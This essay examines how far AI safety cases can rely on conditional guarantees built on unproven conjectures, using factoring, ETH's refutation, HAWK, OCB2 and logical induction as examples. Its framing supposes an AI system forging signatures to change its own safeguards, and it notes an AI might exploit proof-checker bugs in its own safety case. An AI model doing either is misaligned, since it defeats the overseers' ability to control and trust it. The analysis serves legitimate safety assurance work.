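# How much credence a safety case should give to results that depend on unproven conjectures

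## Safety cases, conjectures and conditional guarantees

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence behind it, for the claim that people can use a system for a particular purpose without unacceptable danger. Engineers have written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades, and AI developers have recently begun to write them for their most capable models. Some of the strongest steps such an argument can contain are conditional guarantees, which are theorems that a system has a certain safety property if a certain conjecture is true. A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted. Whoever approves the system has to decide how much to trust such a guarantee.

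Suppose a company wants to run a powerful AI system, and its servers accept a change to the system's safeguards only when the instruction carries a valid digital signature, a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key should be able to compute. An outsider or the AI system itself might try to forge one. For some signature schemes, cryptographers have proved that anyone who could forge signatures could also split very large numbers into their prime factors. Nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer, or proved that none exists. The safety team includes the theorem in its safety case, and an executive has to decide whether to approve it.

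### What goes into a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. For a reactor, the claim might be that it will release no more than a given amount of radiation in a year, and the evidence might be test records and calculations. The argument gives the reasons for thinking the evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a framework for AI systems that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no explanation of how the evidence supports it.

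Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965. Regulators later brought the practice to offshore oil platforms and the railways, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, count six British industries that use it. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization decides how safe is safe enough with a grid of likelihood against severity, in which worse outcomes must be less likely. Clymer and colleagues apply this approach to AI safety cases. They use the term for an argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of deployment is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

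The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks. OpenAI followed later. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aircraft or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

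Most of these documents rely on testing. A red team, meaning a group whose job is to attack the system, looks for ways to make it do harm, and the developer reports that the team failed. Clymer and colleagues point out that the red team is unlikely to have thought of every strategy. Feakins and colleagues similarly complain that AI developers tend to call a system safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its designers made throughout development. A conditional guarantee would help with both problems, because it follows from the design and covers every strategy an attacker could carry out with a given amount of computation, including strategies nobody has imagined. However, the guarantee depends on an unproven conjecture.

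### Fast algorithms, hard problems and reductions

Most of the relevant conjectures are about how long computations take. An algorithm's running time is the number of steps it needs, as a function of the size $n$ of its input. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ small multiplications, which is 10,000 for 100-digit numbers. Trying every setting of $n$ on-off switches takes $2^n$ steps. With 100 switches, this would take about forty trillion years at a billion tries a second. Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

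P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as determining whether a road network connects two towns. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but Fortnow writes that no known method of finding such a group is significantly faster than trying all the possible groups.

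The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each of which offers three options about true-or-false variables, and the task is to choose values that satisfy at least one option in every clause. Take

$$(a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot a \lor c \lor d) \land (\lnot b \lor \lnot c \lor \lnot d),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Making $a$ and $d$ true and $b$ false satisfies all three clauses, whatever $c$ is. With three clauses anyone can do this by eye. With thousands, nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula.

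A reduction is a method that turns any solver for one problem into a solver for another. Suppose a mapmaker wants to colour a map with red, green and blue so that no two neighbouring countries match, but has only a 3-SAT solver. For each country, the mapmaker creates three variables ("France is red", "France is green", "France is blue") and a clause requiring at least one to be true. For each border and each colour, the mapmaker adds a clause such as "France is not red or Spain is not red", repeating one option to bring it up to three. Any solution to the formula gives a colouring of the map. A fast 3-SAT solver would therefore give a fast way to colour maps, so if colouring maps is hard, 3-SAT must be hard too. According to Fortnow, tens of thousands of problems reduce to one another in this way, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none do. A problem is NP-hard if every problem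 in NP reduces to it, and 3-SAT is one such problem.

A hardness assumption is a conjecture that no algorithm solves a given problem within a given amount of computation. Two examples are the conjectures that no polynomial-time algorithm factors whole numbers and that none solves 3-SAT.

It matters which inputs the assumption covers. A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on at least some inputs, and hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, half of all whole numbers are even, so anyone can find a factor of a randomly chosen number half the time, even if some numbers were impossibly hard to factor. The signature scheme above needs a key generator that produces hard numbers nearly every time, so worst-case hardness is not enough. This is why the generator multiplies two large random primes instead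 of simply picking a large number.

### Three conjectures

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm, or equivalently that 3-SAT has none. It has been open since 1971, and most researchers believe it is true. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt by a fleet of AI agents that had not yet settled it.

The planted clique conjecture is directly about average inputs. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people are friends, the largest clique (a group who are all friends with each other) will almost certainly have fewer than 40 members. A larger clique can be planted by picking 200 people at random and making them all friends. The conjecture, which is also open, is that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell a network with a planted clique from one without, so long as the clique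 is much smaller than the square root of the number of people (here 1,000).

The Unique Games conjecture concerns a network, a set of colours, and a rule for each link that pairs off the colours at its two ends, so that the colour of one end determines what the other should be. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes very hard once a few rules may fail. Specifically, for every small $\varepsilon$, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell networks in which some colouring obeys a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules from networks in which no colouring obeys more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) gives a formal version. If the conjecture is true, then unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm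 can approximate any of a long list of optimisation problems even slightly better than the standard method does. OpenAI published a proof in October 2026, with a certificate for the proof-checking program Lean (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Because the proof establishes NP-hardness, results that used to depend on Unique Games now depend on P ≠ NP.

### Why the theorems need conjectures at all

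Proving that a problem is easy takes one fast algorithm, but proving that it is hard requires ruling out every possible fast algorithm. Mathematicians can do this for problems constructed to be hard and for restricted types of algorithm. For example, they can prove that sorting $n$ items by comparing pairs takes roughly $n \log n$ comparisons. They can't do it for almost any of the problems that security or safety arguments would need. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that the field lacks the tools to prove strong unconditional results of this type and relies on hardness assumptions instead. He named two assumptions that nobody could be completely confident in: Unique Games and the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns how slow any satisfiability algorithm must be. Ten years later, Unique Games has been proved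 and the strong exponential-time hypothesis has been disproved.

Some of the difficulty of settling P versus NP is provable. Maier mentions three barriers, each of which rules out a family of techniques. The oldest uses oracles, imaginary devices that answer some fixed type of question in a single step. Many proofs about algorithms would remain valid if every algorithm had access to the same oracle. But P equals NP with some oracles and not with others, so no proof of that type can settle the question, as Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026).

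This picture is less secure than it was a few months ago. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as an easier problem to solve first. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a sum of products of entries from an $n \times n$ table of numbers, in a polynomial number of operations. Anthropic's lower bound, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, is $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ operations, where the $\Omega$ hides an unspecified constant. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI's bound has $5/4$ in place of $4/3$, and the best known method takes about $2^n$ operations. Anthropic's bound is far below what people believe the true number to be. If the hidden constant were 1,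 the bound for a table with 1,024 rows would be about three million operations, or about three per entry, while the best known method takes about $2^{1024}$. The bound also doesn't apply to ordinary programs, which can inspect the digits of a number and branch on what they find.

Within days, OpenAI followed with a proof that its own October method for multiplying matrices, which takes about $n^{2.25}$ steps, is optimal for the same restricted type of computation. Gasarch had been wondering whether 2.25 might be the best possible exponent, but he admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

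In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says he still thinks P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, so it is hard to know how much weight to give his view. For now, a safety team that wants a guarantee against all attackers with limited computing power will almost always have to accept one that depends on an unproven conjecture.

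### The form of a conditional guarantee

Such a theorem usually looks like this:

> If no algorithm solves problem X within T steps, then no attacker limited to T′ steps can make system S fail, except with probability at most ε.

The proof is a reduction. It assumes that a successful attacker exists and uses that attacker to build a solver for X. In the signature example, the solver gives the forger a public key containing the number to be factored, then extracts the factors from the forgery. If X is hard, no such forger can exist.

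An executive who relies on a conditional guarantee is relying partly on the conjecture being true. That is a mathematical question, and the answer doesn't depend on the company or its servers.

The safety case also claims that the conjecture, if true, would make this particular system safe, which depends heavily on the system's details. The key might be too short. An attacker might steal it, talk an employee into signing a bad instruction, or find a bug that makes the server skip the check, all without factoring anything. The conjecture may cover only ordinary computers, while a large enough quantum computer could factor quickly. It may also not cover the specific numbers the system uses, since P ≠ NP could be true even if every number the key generator produces is easy to factor.

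Credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, gives a rough way to combine the two. Someone with credence 0.95 in the conjecture, and credence 0.8 that the system is safe in the relevant respect if the conjecture is true, can have credence of only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 that the guarantee makes the system safe in that respect. The probability of a catastrophe may be lower than the remaining 0.24, because the system may have further protections and attackers may never find the flaw. Still, 0.24 is 240 times the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as their example, and something else in the safety case has to make up the difference.

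A conjecture can also be false without creating a practical risk. Suppose someone discovered an algorithm that factors any $n$-bit number in $n^{100}$ steps. This would disprove the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm factors whole numbers, so a theorem that relied on the conjecture would no longer guarantee anything. But the algorithm would take $2^{1100}$ steps for a 2,048-bit key, while trying every possible divisor up to the square root takes at most $2^{1024}$. The company would lose its guarantee even though the algorithm wouldn't help anyone forge a signature.

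## What separates a conjecture from the safety claim built on it

The conjecture that factoring is hard describes how running times grow as numbers get longer without limit. The company in the signature example, however, has one 2,048-bit key and needs to prevent anyone from forging a signature under it until the system is retired. Its safety case therefore has to establish the operational claim that nobody can solve the factoring problem at that size, with available computing power, during the deployment.

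The operational claim requires several assumptions beyond the conjecture. The problem has to be hard at the size in use and on the kind of input the system generates. The reduction has to be efficient enough to leave a useful guarantee, and its proof has to be correct. If the proof replaces a component with an idealised version, the real component has to be good enough to stand in for it. Attackers also have to have no method unknown to the safety team. Each of these assumptions has failed somewhere, sometimes while the conjecture stayed intact. In one recent case, the conjecture turned out to be false and nothing changed in practice.

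### The exponential time hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) concerns $k$-SAT, in which each clause has $k$ literals. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) says that SETH holds if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps. SETH implies ETH, so a refutation of ETH would also refute SETH.

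Both are asymptotic statements, which describe growth as inputs become arbitrarily large. An operational claim is concrete and gives the cost at a stated size. Even if ETH were true, it would not supply that cost. The constant $c$ could be one in a billion, and then $2^{cn}$ would equal 2 for a formula with a billion variables.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted ETH, and Anthropic released a refutation of its own soon afterwards. For any fixed clause length, OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions of a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses in time

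$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

where each $O$ hides an unspecified constant. ETH required the exponent to stay above some fixed fraction of $n$. In the new bound the fraction shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1, the fraction would be about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for $10^{100}$ variables. For comparison, Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 3-SAT algorithm from 1985 whose running time grows like $1.618^n$, or about $2^{0.69n}$. At a million variables the old algorithm would still have the better bound.

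Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of the method. Counting a formula's solutions takes far fewer steps if the formula splits into separate parts. With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ possible settings, but if the variables fall into two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, counting each group separately and multiplying the results takes only $2 \times 2^{50}$ tries. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm constructs a family of altered formulas, one for each value of a number $T$. At $T=0$ the formula is the original, and at certain other values it very nearly splits.

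The paper's example is the formula $(a \lor b) \land (b \lor c)$, which has five solutions among its eight settings. The two clauses share $b$, so their solutions can't be counted separately. To count them together, we can score each clause with a polynomial that is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails, multiply the scores, and add up the products over all settings. If we replace $b$ in the second clause with the blend $(1-T)b + Tc$, this total becomes $5 - 2T$. At $T=1$ the second clause depends only on $c$, so the total is a product of two small counts, $3 \times 1 = 3$. The total falls by 2 for each unit increase in $T$, so going back to $T=0$ gives $3 + 2 = 5$, the correct count.

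For a large formula, the total is a polynomial of high degree, and the algorithm needs its value and many of its rates of change at several splitting points. The rates of change take a lot of computation because the formula splits only at exactly those points. Balancing these computations limits how finely the algorithm can divide the variables, and the number of groups grows slightly more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$. This growth is enough to beat every fixed fraction of $n$ eventually. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method in an appendix, which gives a similar kind of saving.

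The refutation is not in doubt. OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked that the Lean statement is the intended one. China Science Daily reported that OpenAI asked the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the outside checking, and that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali then posted simpler proofs. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

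To find out when the new algorithm would start to help, one needs the hidden constants, which OpenAI's paper doesn't give. Dias and Lima first calculated how many variables a formula would need before the bound fell below the $2^n$ of exhaustive search, for several possible values of the constant in the exponent:

| Constant in the exponent | Any formula | Formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable |
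|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{32}$ | about 55 |
| 3 | $10^{126}$ | about 8,100 |
| 10 | $10^{3517}$ | $10^{43}$ |

Tracing the constant through the proof gives a value of about 600,000 for random 3-SAT formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, a standard source of hard examples. With this constant, the bound improves on exhaustive search only when the number of variables exceeds $2^{500{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

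Szeider reached a similar conclusion from the algorithm's parameter settings. The algorithm behind the best bound tries every assignment of the variables when there are fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That threshold has 39,457 digits, whereas the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper searches exhaustively up to $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

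ETH is false, but no formula that anyone could store has become easier to solve. These thresholds are specific to OpenAI's algorithm, and someone may find another with far smaller constants. For now, an operational claim about 3-SAT at a particular size has the same support it had in September. That support comes from decades of attempts to write faster solvers and from knowing how fast the best ones are, and it never depended on ETH.

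A safety case that cited ETH would still have lost the theorem it relied on, though its writers could probably recover most of it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. This hypothesis states that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves all formulas of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps. OpenAI's exponent is well above that, so the older hypothesis survives. For the problem of choosing the fewest towns that together touch every road, ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of towns $n$. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out exponents such as $n^{0.99}$ and $n^{0.999}$, which is nearly as strong. Brunner and colleagues give a general method for converting theorems from ETH to the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The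 converted theorems are also asymptotic, so they imply no minimum running time for any particular road network.

### Key sizes and the HAWK signature scheme

HAWK shows the opposite problem, because its asymptotic security survived but its concrete security did not. It is a candidate in the US standards agency NIST's competition for signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. Its security depends on the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the rotation that turns one given lattice into another. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions.

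*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster attack on HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK that its designers offered as a test target. Cryptographers had thought that recovering a HAWK-256 key would take about $2^{64}$ steps. The new attack takes about $2^{38}$, which is 67 million times fewer. At a billion steps a second, the expected time falls from 585 years to under five minutes. Real steps are slower, but the demonstration still finished within hours.

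The attack takes exponential time, like the best one before it. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break, and the designers could restore the intended security by doubling the key size, though this would remove much of HAWK's appeal, which is mainly its efficiency. A safety case that relied only on attacks taking exponential time would still be correct, but one that used the old estimate to choose a key size would greatly overstate the key's security.

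Another team had also claimed that HAWK was asymptotically weak, based on an attack that was supposed to run in polynomial time. Their argument depended on four unproved assumptions about the attack's behaviour, and they had not implemented it. Saarinen (2026), in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*, implemented and ran the attack. The running time grew in a way consistent with an exponential, and one of the four assumptions turned out to be faulty. Claims that a scheme is broken can thus rest on conjectures, as claims of security do, and a safety team shouldn't abandon a scheme solely because someone has published an untested attack. Anthropic's attack is more convincing because its code recovers keys.

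### Worst-case conjectures and typical inputs

Anthropic's attack exploits a symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses. It doesn't affect lattice-based cryptography in general, and the lattice isomorphism problem may be as hard as ever on other lattices. The attack therefore doesn't refute a conjecture that the problem is hard in the worst case, but such a conjecture wouldn't have protected HAWK users.

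Randomly chosen inputs can also be easier than the worst ones. Well before ETH was refuted, some researchers had conjectured that the best algorithms for $k$-SAT were close to optimal, and that none could run in time $2^{n(1-f(k)/k)}$ for any function $f$ that grows without limit. Others had conjectured that random formulas near a critical ratio of clauses to variables were among the hard cases. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* gives an algorithm that beats the conjectured limit on random formulas, with $f(k)$ growing like $\log k$. The algorithm does equally well on planted formulas, which are generated by picking a solution and then drawing clauses that it satisfies.

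Planted problems are the ones that matter for security, because a key generator has to produce each problem together with its secret answer. The safety team therefore has to assume that problems made exactly the way its own generator makes them are hard.

### How much a reduction loses

Even if the assumption covers the right inputs at the right size, some of the security can be lost in the reduction. Suppose the team assumes that solving a certain problem takes at least $2^{80}$ steps, which cryptographers call 80 bits of security. At a billion steps a second, this would take 38 million years. The team also has a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who can forge signatures can solve the problem.

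The proof might work as follows. The solver has an instance of the problem and access to a forger. It hides the instance in one of the messages that the forger might choose to forge, and hopes that the forger picks that one. If the forger considers $2^{40}$ messages before choosing, the solver guesses right about once in $2^{40}$ attempts, so it has to run the forger about $2^{40}$ times. A forger that needs $F$ steps therefore gives a solver that needs about $2^{40} \times F$. The assumption says that this product is at least $2^{80}$, so

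$$F \ge \frac{2^{80}}{2^{40}} = 2^{40}.$$

The theorem guarantees only 40 bits of security. A computer doing a billion steps a second would finish $2^{40}$ steps in 18 minutes.

Forging a signature may still take much longer than 18 minutes. The proof may give too low a bound, and the fastest forgery may really take $2^{80}$ steps. But the theorem provides no evidence about attacks that take between $2^{40}$ and $2^{80}$ steps, so the safety case would have to rule them out in some other way. The team could instead use longer keys, so that the underlying problem takes $2^{120}$ steps and the theorem guarantees 80 bits of security. Or it could look for a tight reduction, in which the solver needs little more work than the forger.

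A loss of this kind can be invisible in an asymptotic theorem. A reduction that multiplies the work by $n^4$ still counts as polynomial-time, but when $n = 1{,}024$ the factor is $2^{40}$.

*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) states results about hash functions in concrete terms. They account for the attacker's running time, the bits it reads and writes, the queries it makes, and the time needed to answer each query. A safety team can put its own numbers into such a theorem. If a theorem established only that a polynomial-time reduction exists, the team would have to work out the loss from the proof.

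### Errors in the proof

OCB2 is a method for encrypting messages and detecting tampering. It uses a block cipher, an algorithm that scrambles short blocks of data with a secret key. It was published in 2004 with a proof that it was secure if the block cipher was, and became part of an international standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker who knows almost all of one message and sees its encryption can forge others.

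OCB2 was broken without anyone breaking a block cipher. Its proof relied on a component that is secure only under certain restrictions, which OCB2 did not always meet. Inoue and Minematsu noticed what looked like a small flaw while rereading the proof for educational purposes. They believed the design was sound and tried to repair the proof, but after several failed attempts they found an attack instead. Their first attack did not reveal the contents of messages, but within about three weeks other researchers had found ways to recover the full text.

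The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", which seems fair, since OCB2 had been public for fourteen years and cryptographers trusted it largely because of its proof. The error had nothing to do with any conjecture, so a safety team that assessed only the hardness assumption would have missed it. However, the versions before and after OCB2 did not share the flaw, and researchers have proposed repairs that can be proven secure.

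Referees catch some mistakes like this. In 2026 a referee found a gap in a report on complexity theory, and the *Retraction Note* (2026) acknowledges that every result in the report depended on the faulty lemma. Checking a proof by computer is more thorough. A proof checker lets a proof use a theorem about a component only if the proof establishes all of the theorem's conditions, so it would probably have rejected the OCB2 proof where those conditions fail.

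Proof checkers have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bogus argument to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report. According to the release note (Lean, 2026), an independent checker didn't have this bug, but someone could write a proof exploiting it together with a separate bug in that checker. Lean's developers also fixed another bug, where both programs accepted the same bogus proof.

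A bug in a proof checker is little reason to doubt the machine-checked proofs of 2026. Nobody is likely to exploit such a bug by accident, and for ETH there are several proofs that people can read. The bug matters more if the author of a proof has a motive to cheat. If an AI system wrote the proof in its own safety case, the safety team should run the proof through more than one checker and have a person confirm that the theorem as written is the one the safety case needs.

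### Idealised models

A proof can be correct and still describe something other than the system people build. Suppose a company performs a long calculation for a customer and wants to show that the answer is right. In an interactive proof, the customer sends random challenges that a dishonest company could answer only by luck. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the need for this exchange. The company generates the challenges itself by putting what it has written so far through a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short, random-looking string. Anyone can then check the finished proof.

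Cryptographers can prove that this method is safe if the hash function is a random oracle, a function whose outputs are completely random. Real hash functions are fixed programs that anyone can read. Cryptographers knew that the method could fail with a real hash function, but only for protocols designed to fail.

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows a failure in a standard protocol used in practice. For any hash function, there is a calculation for which a cheater can produce a valid-looking proof of a false result. The paper also shows that for any calculation and any desired output, correct or not, a cheater can write another program that computes the same thing and has an acceptable proof of the desired output. Any guarantee would therefore have to depend on the program's code as well as on what it computes.

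Opinions differ on how much this matters. The cryptography blog post *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls the idealised models "bogus" and warns that they sometimes create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in the real world. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, describes the result as exciting in theory but highly contrived, and predicts no practical attacks. For a safety case, much depends on who writes the program. The main attack is less of a threat to a customer who chose the program before the company had any influence over it than to one who accepts whatever program the company supplies.

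In both cases the theorem about random oracles is still true, and nobody has refuted a hardness assumption. The safety team has to argue separately that the real hash function is good enough for this use. The team can't prove this in general, because the claim is false for some programs.

### What attackers know

Hash functions raise a more basic difficulty. Signature schemes usually hash a message and sign the short result. If someone finds two messages with the same hash, called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. The natural assumption is that no efficient algorithm finds collisions in the company's hash function.

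The assumption that no short, fast program can find a collision is false for every hash function with more possible messages than hashes. Some two messages must have the same hash, and Rogaway points out that a program that stores those two messages and prints them therefore exists. Nobody can write that program for a function considered collision-resistant, because nobody knows which messages to store. *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains that when people call a hash function collision-resistant, they mean that "no human being knows the algorithm, at least so far as we know".

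Likewise, there is certainly a program that prints the two prime factors of the public number in the company's signing key. The conjecture that factoring is hard avoids this problem because, while the company uses only one number, the conjecture covers infinitely many, and no program could store the factors of them all.

A safety case needs the claim that nobody will know of an algorithm during the deployment, not that none exists, because an undiscovered algorithm does no harm.

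The theorem has to match the kind of conjecture it relies on. Cryptographers usually state their results in the form "if there is an effective attack on the system, then there is an effective way to find collisions". For a fixed hash function this is worthless, because an effective way to find collisions exists whether or not the system is secure. Rogaway's solution is to write out the reduction explicitly, so that the theorem gives instructions for turning any attack on the system into a collision. Then if nobody can find a collision, nobody can attack the system. In the strongest version, the instructions require only the ability to run the attack, so they work even if the attacker doesn't understand why their program works.

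Unlike a mathematical statement, the claim that no attack is known can be true one day and false the next. HAWK had been through two rounds of expert review over two years when Mythos found an attack on it. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and its supervisor was not a lattice specialist. Anthropic informed HAWK's designers in June and published in late July, so for several weeks a few people knew of a weakness that others had no particular reason to suspect. A criminal or an intelligence agency would have had good reason to keep it secret longer.

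A safety case that depends on nobody knowing of an attack should specify whose knowledge it covers and over what period. Two years of review is decent evidence that human specialists don't know of an attack, but much weaker evidence that an AI model with a $100,000 budget won't find one next year, when many systems will still be in use.

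## What it means to assign a probability to a mathematical statement

A credence of 0.95 in a conjecture differs from a forecaster's 95% chance of rain. Rain depends on events that nobody has observed yet, whereas the axioms of mathematics may already settle the conjecture. If they do, standard probability theory requires a credence of 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. Anyone who writes 0.95 into a safety case therefore needs another account of what the number means.

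### The problem of logical omniscience

The argument against 0.95 relies on two rules of probability. Every logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", has probability 1. And if one statement logically implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A provable conjecture follows from the axioms, so anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of the conjecture, even if nobody has found a proof. A refutable conjecture must likewise have probability 0. Only statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute can have a probability in between.

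*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms alone, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A perfectly coherent reasoner would therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Real reasoners can't meet it because any set of axioms has infinitely many consequences, and working them out takes time. The requirement also doesn't help anyone choose a credence. In September 2026 the only coherent credence in the exponential time hypothesis was 0, but nobody outside the AI companies could have known that. Researchers with credences of 0.99 and 0.01 were both incoherent, and the standard theory gives no reason to prefer one credence to the other.

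The usual argument for coherence involves a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in a conjecture and will therefore sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the conjecture is true. A bookie who has a proof can buy the ticket and be sure of a 10-cent profit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out, crediting the philosopher Ellery Eells, that the bookie only has to know one logical fact that the other person doesn't. Avoiding every Dutch book would therefore take logical omniscience. But losing to a bookie who knows more isn't a sign of irrationality, since the same thing would happen to anyone who bet on a horse race against someone who had already seen the result.

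### Rules for limited reasoners

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker rules for people who can't see every logical connection. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a credence that can change through thinking alone. For example, a chess player who sees the whole board and knows the rules can still become more or less confident of winning while analysing a position.

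Suppose someone wants to know whether 2,047 is prime. About 13% of whole numbers around that size are prime, so 0.13 is a reasonable starting credence. The number is odd, which doubles the credence to 0.26. It isn't divisible by 3, 5 or 7, which raises the credence to about 0.57, and ruling out 11, 13, 17 and 19 raises it to about 0.77. But 23 divides the number, so the credence falls to 0. Each earlier credence was sensible given the calculations done by then, although the standard theory counts them all as incoherent. Someone who had to bet after trying 19 would have done well to use 0.77.

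*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) starts from a complaint by Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory of personal probability. Someone who had to bet on a distant digit of π could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. To solve this, Hacking replaces logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. A statement must get probability 1 only if the person knows it is true, and one statement must be at least as probable as another only if the person knows that the other implies it. On this view, a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) shows irrationality only if the person could have foreseen the loss.

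Haim Gaifman's 2004 account of reasoning with limited resources takes this further. The reasoner considers a limited set of statements at a time, and the credences in that set must be coherent as far as the reasoner can deduce. A safety team could check its own credences this way. If P equalled NP, factoring would have a polynomial-time algorithm, so the hardness of factoring (the conjecture that no such algorithm exists) implies P ≠ NP. A team that gives the hardness of factoring a credence of 0.97 and P ≠ NP only 0.95 has therefore made a mistake, which it can find and correct without knowing whether either conjecture is true.

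These rules identify conflicts among credences but still allow many different values. Before learning that 23 divides 2,047, a person could assign a credence of 0.01 or 0.77 to 2,047 being prime without violating any logical relation they know about. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize proposals that relax the rules until someone finds a proof for leaving open what probability the statement should have in the meantime.

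### Logical induction

"Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a standard that constrains credences in mathematical statements before they are proved. It adapts the Dutch book argument by limiting the bookie's computing power. A reasoner may lose some bets, as long as no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount from it.

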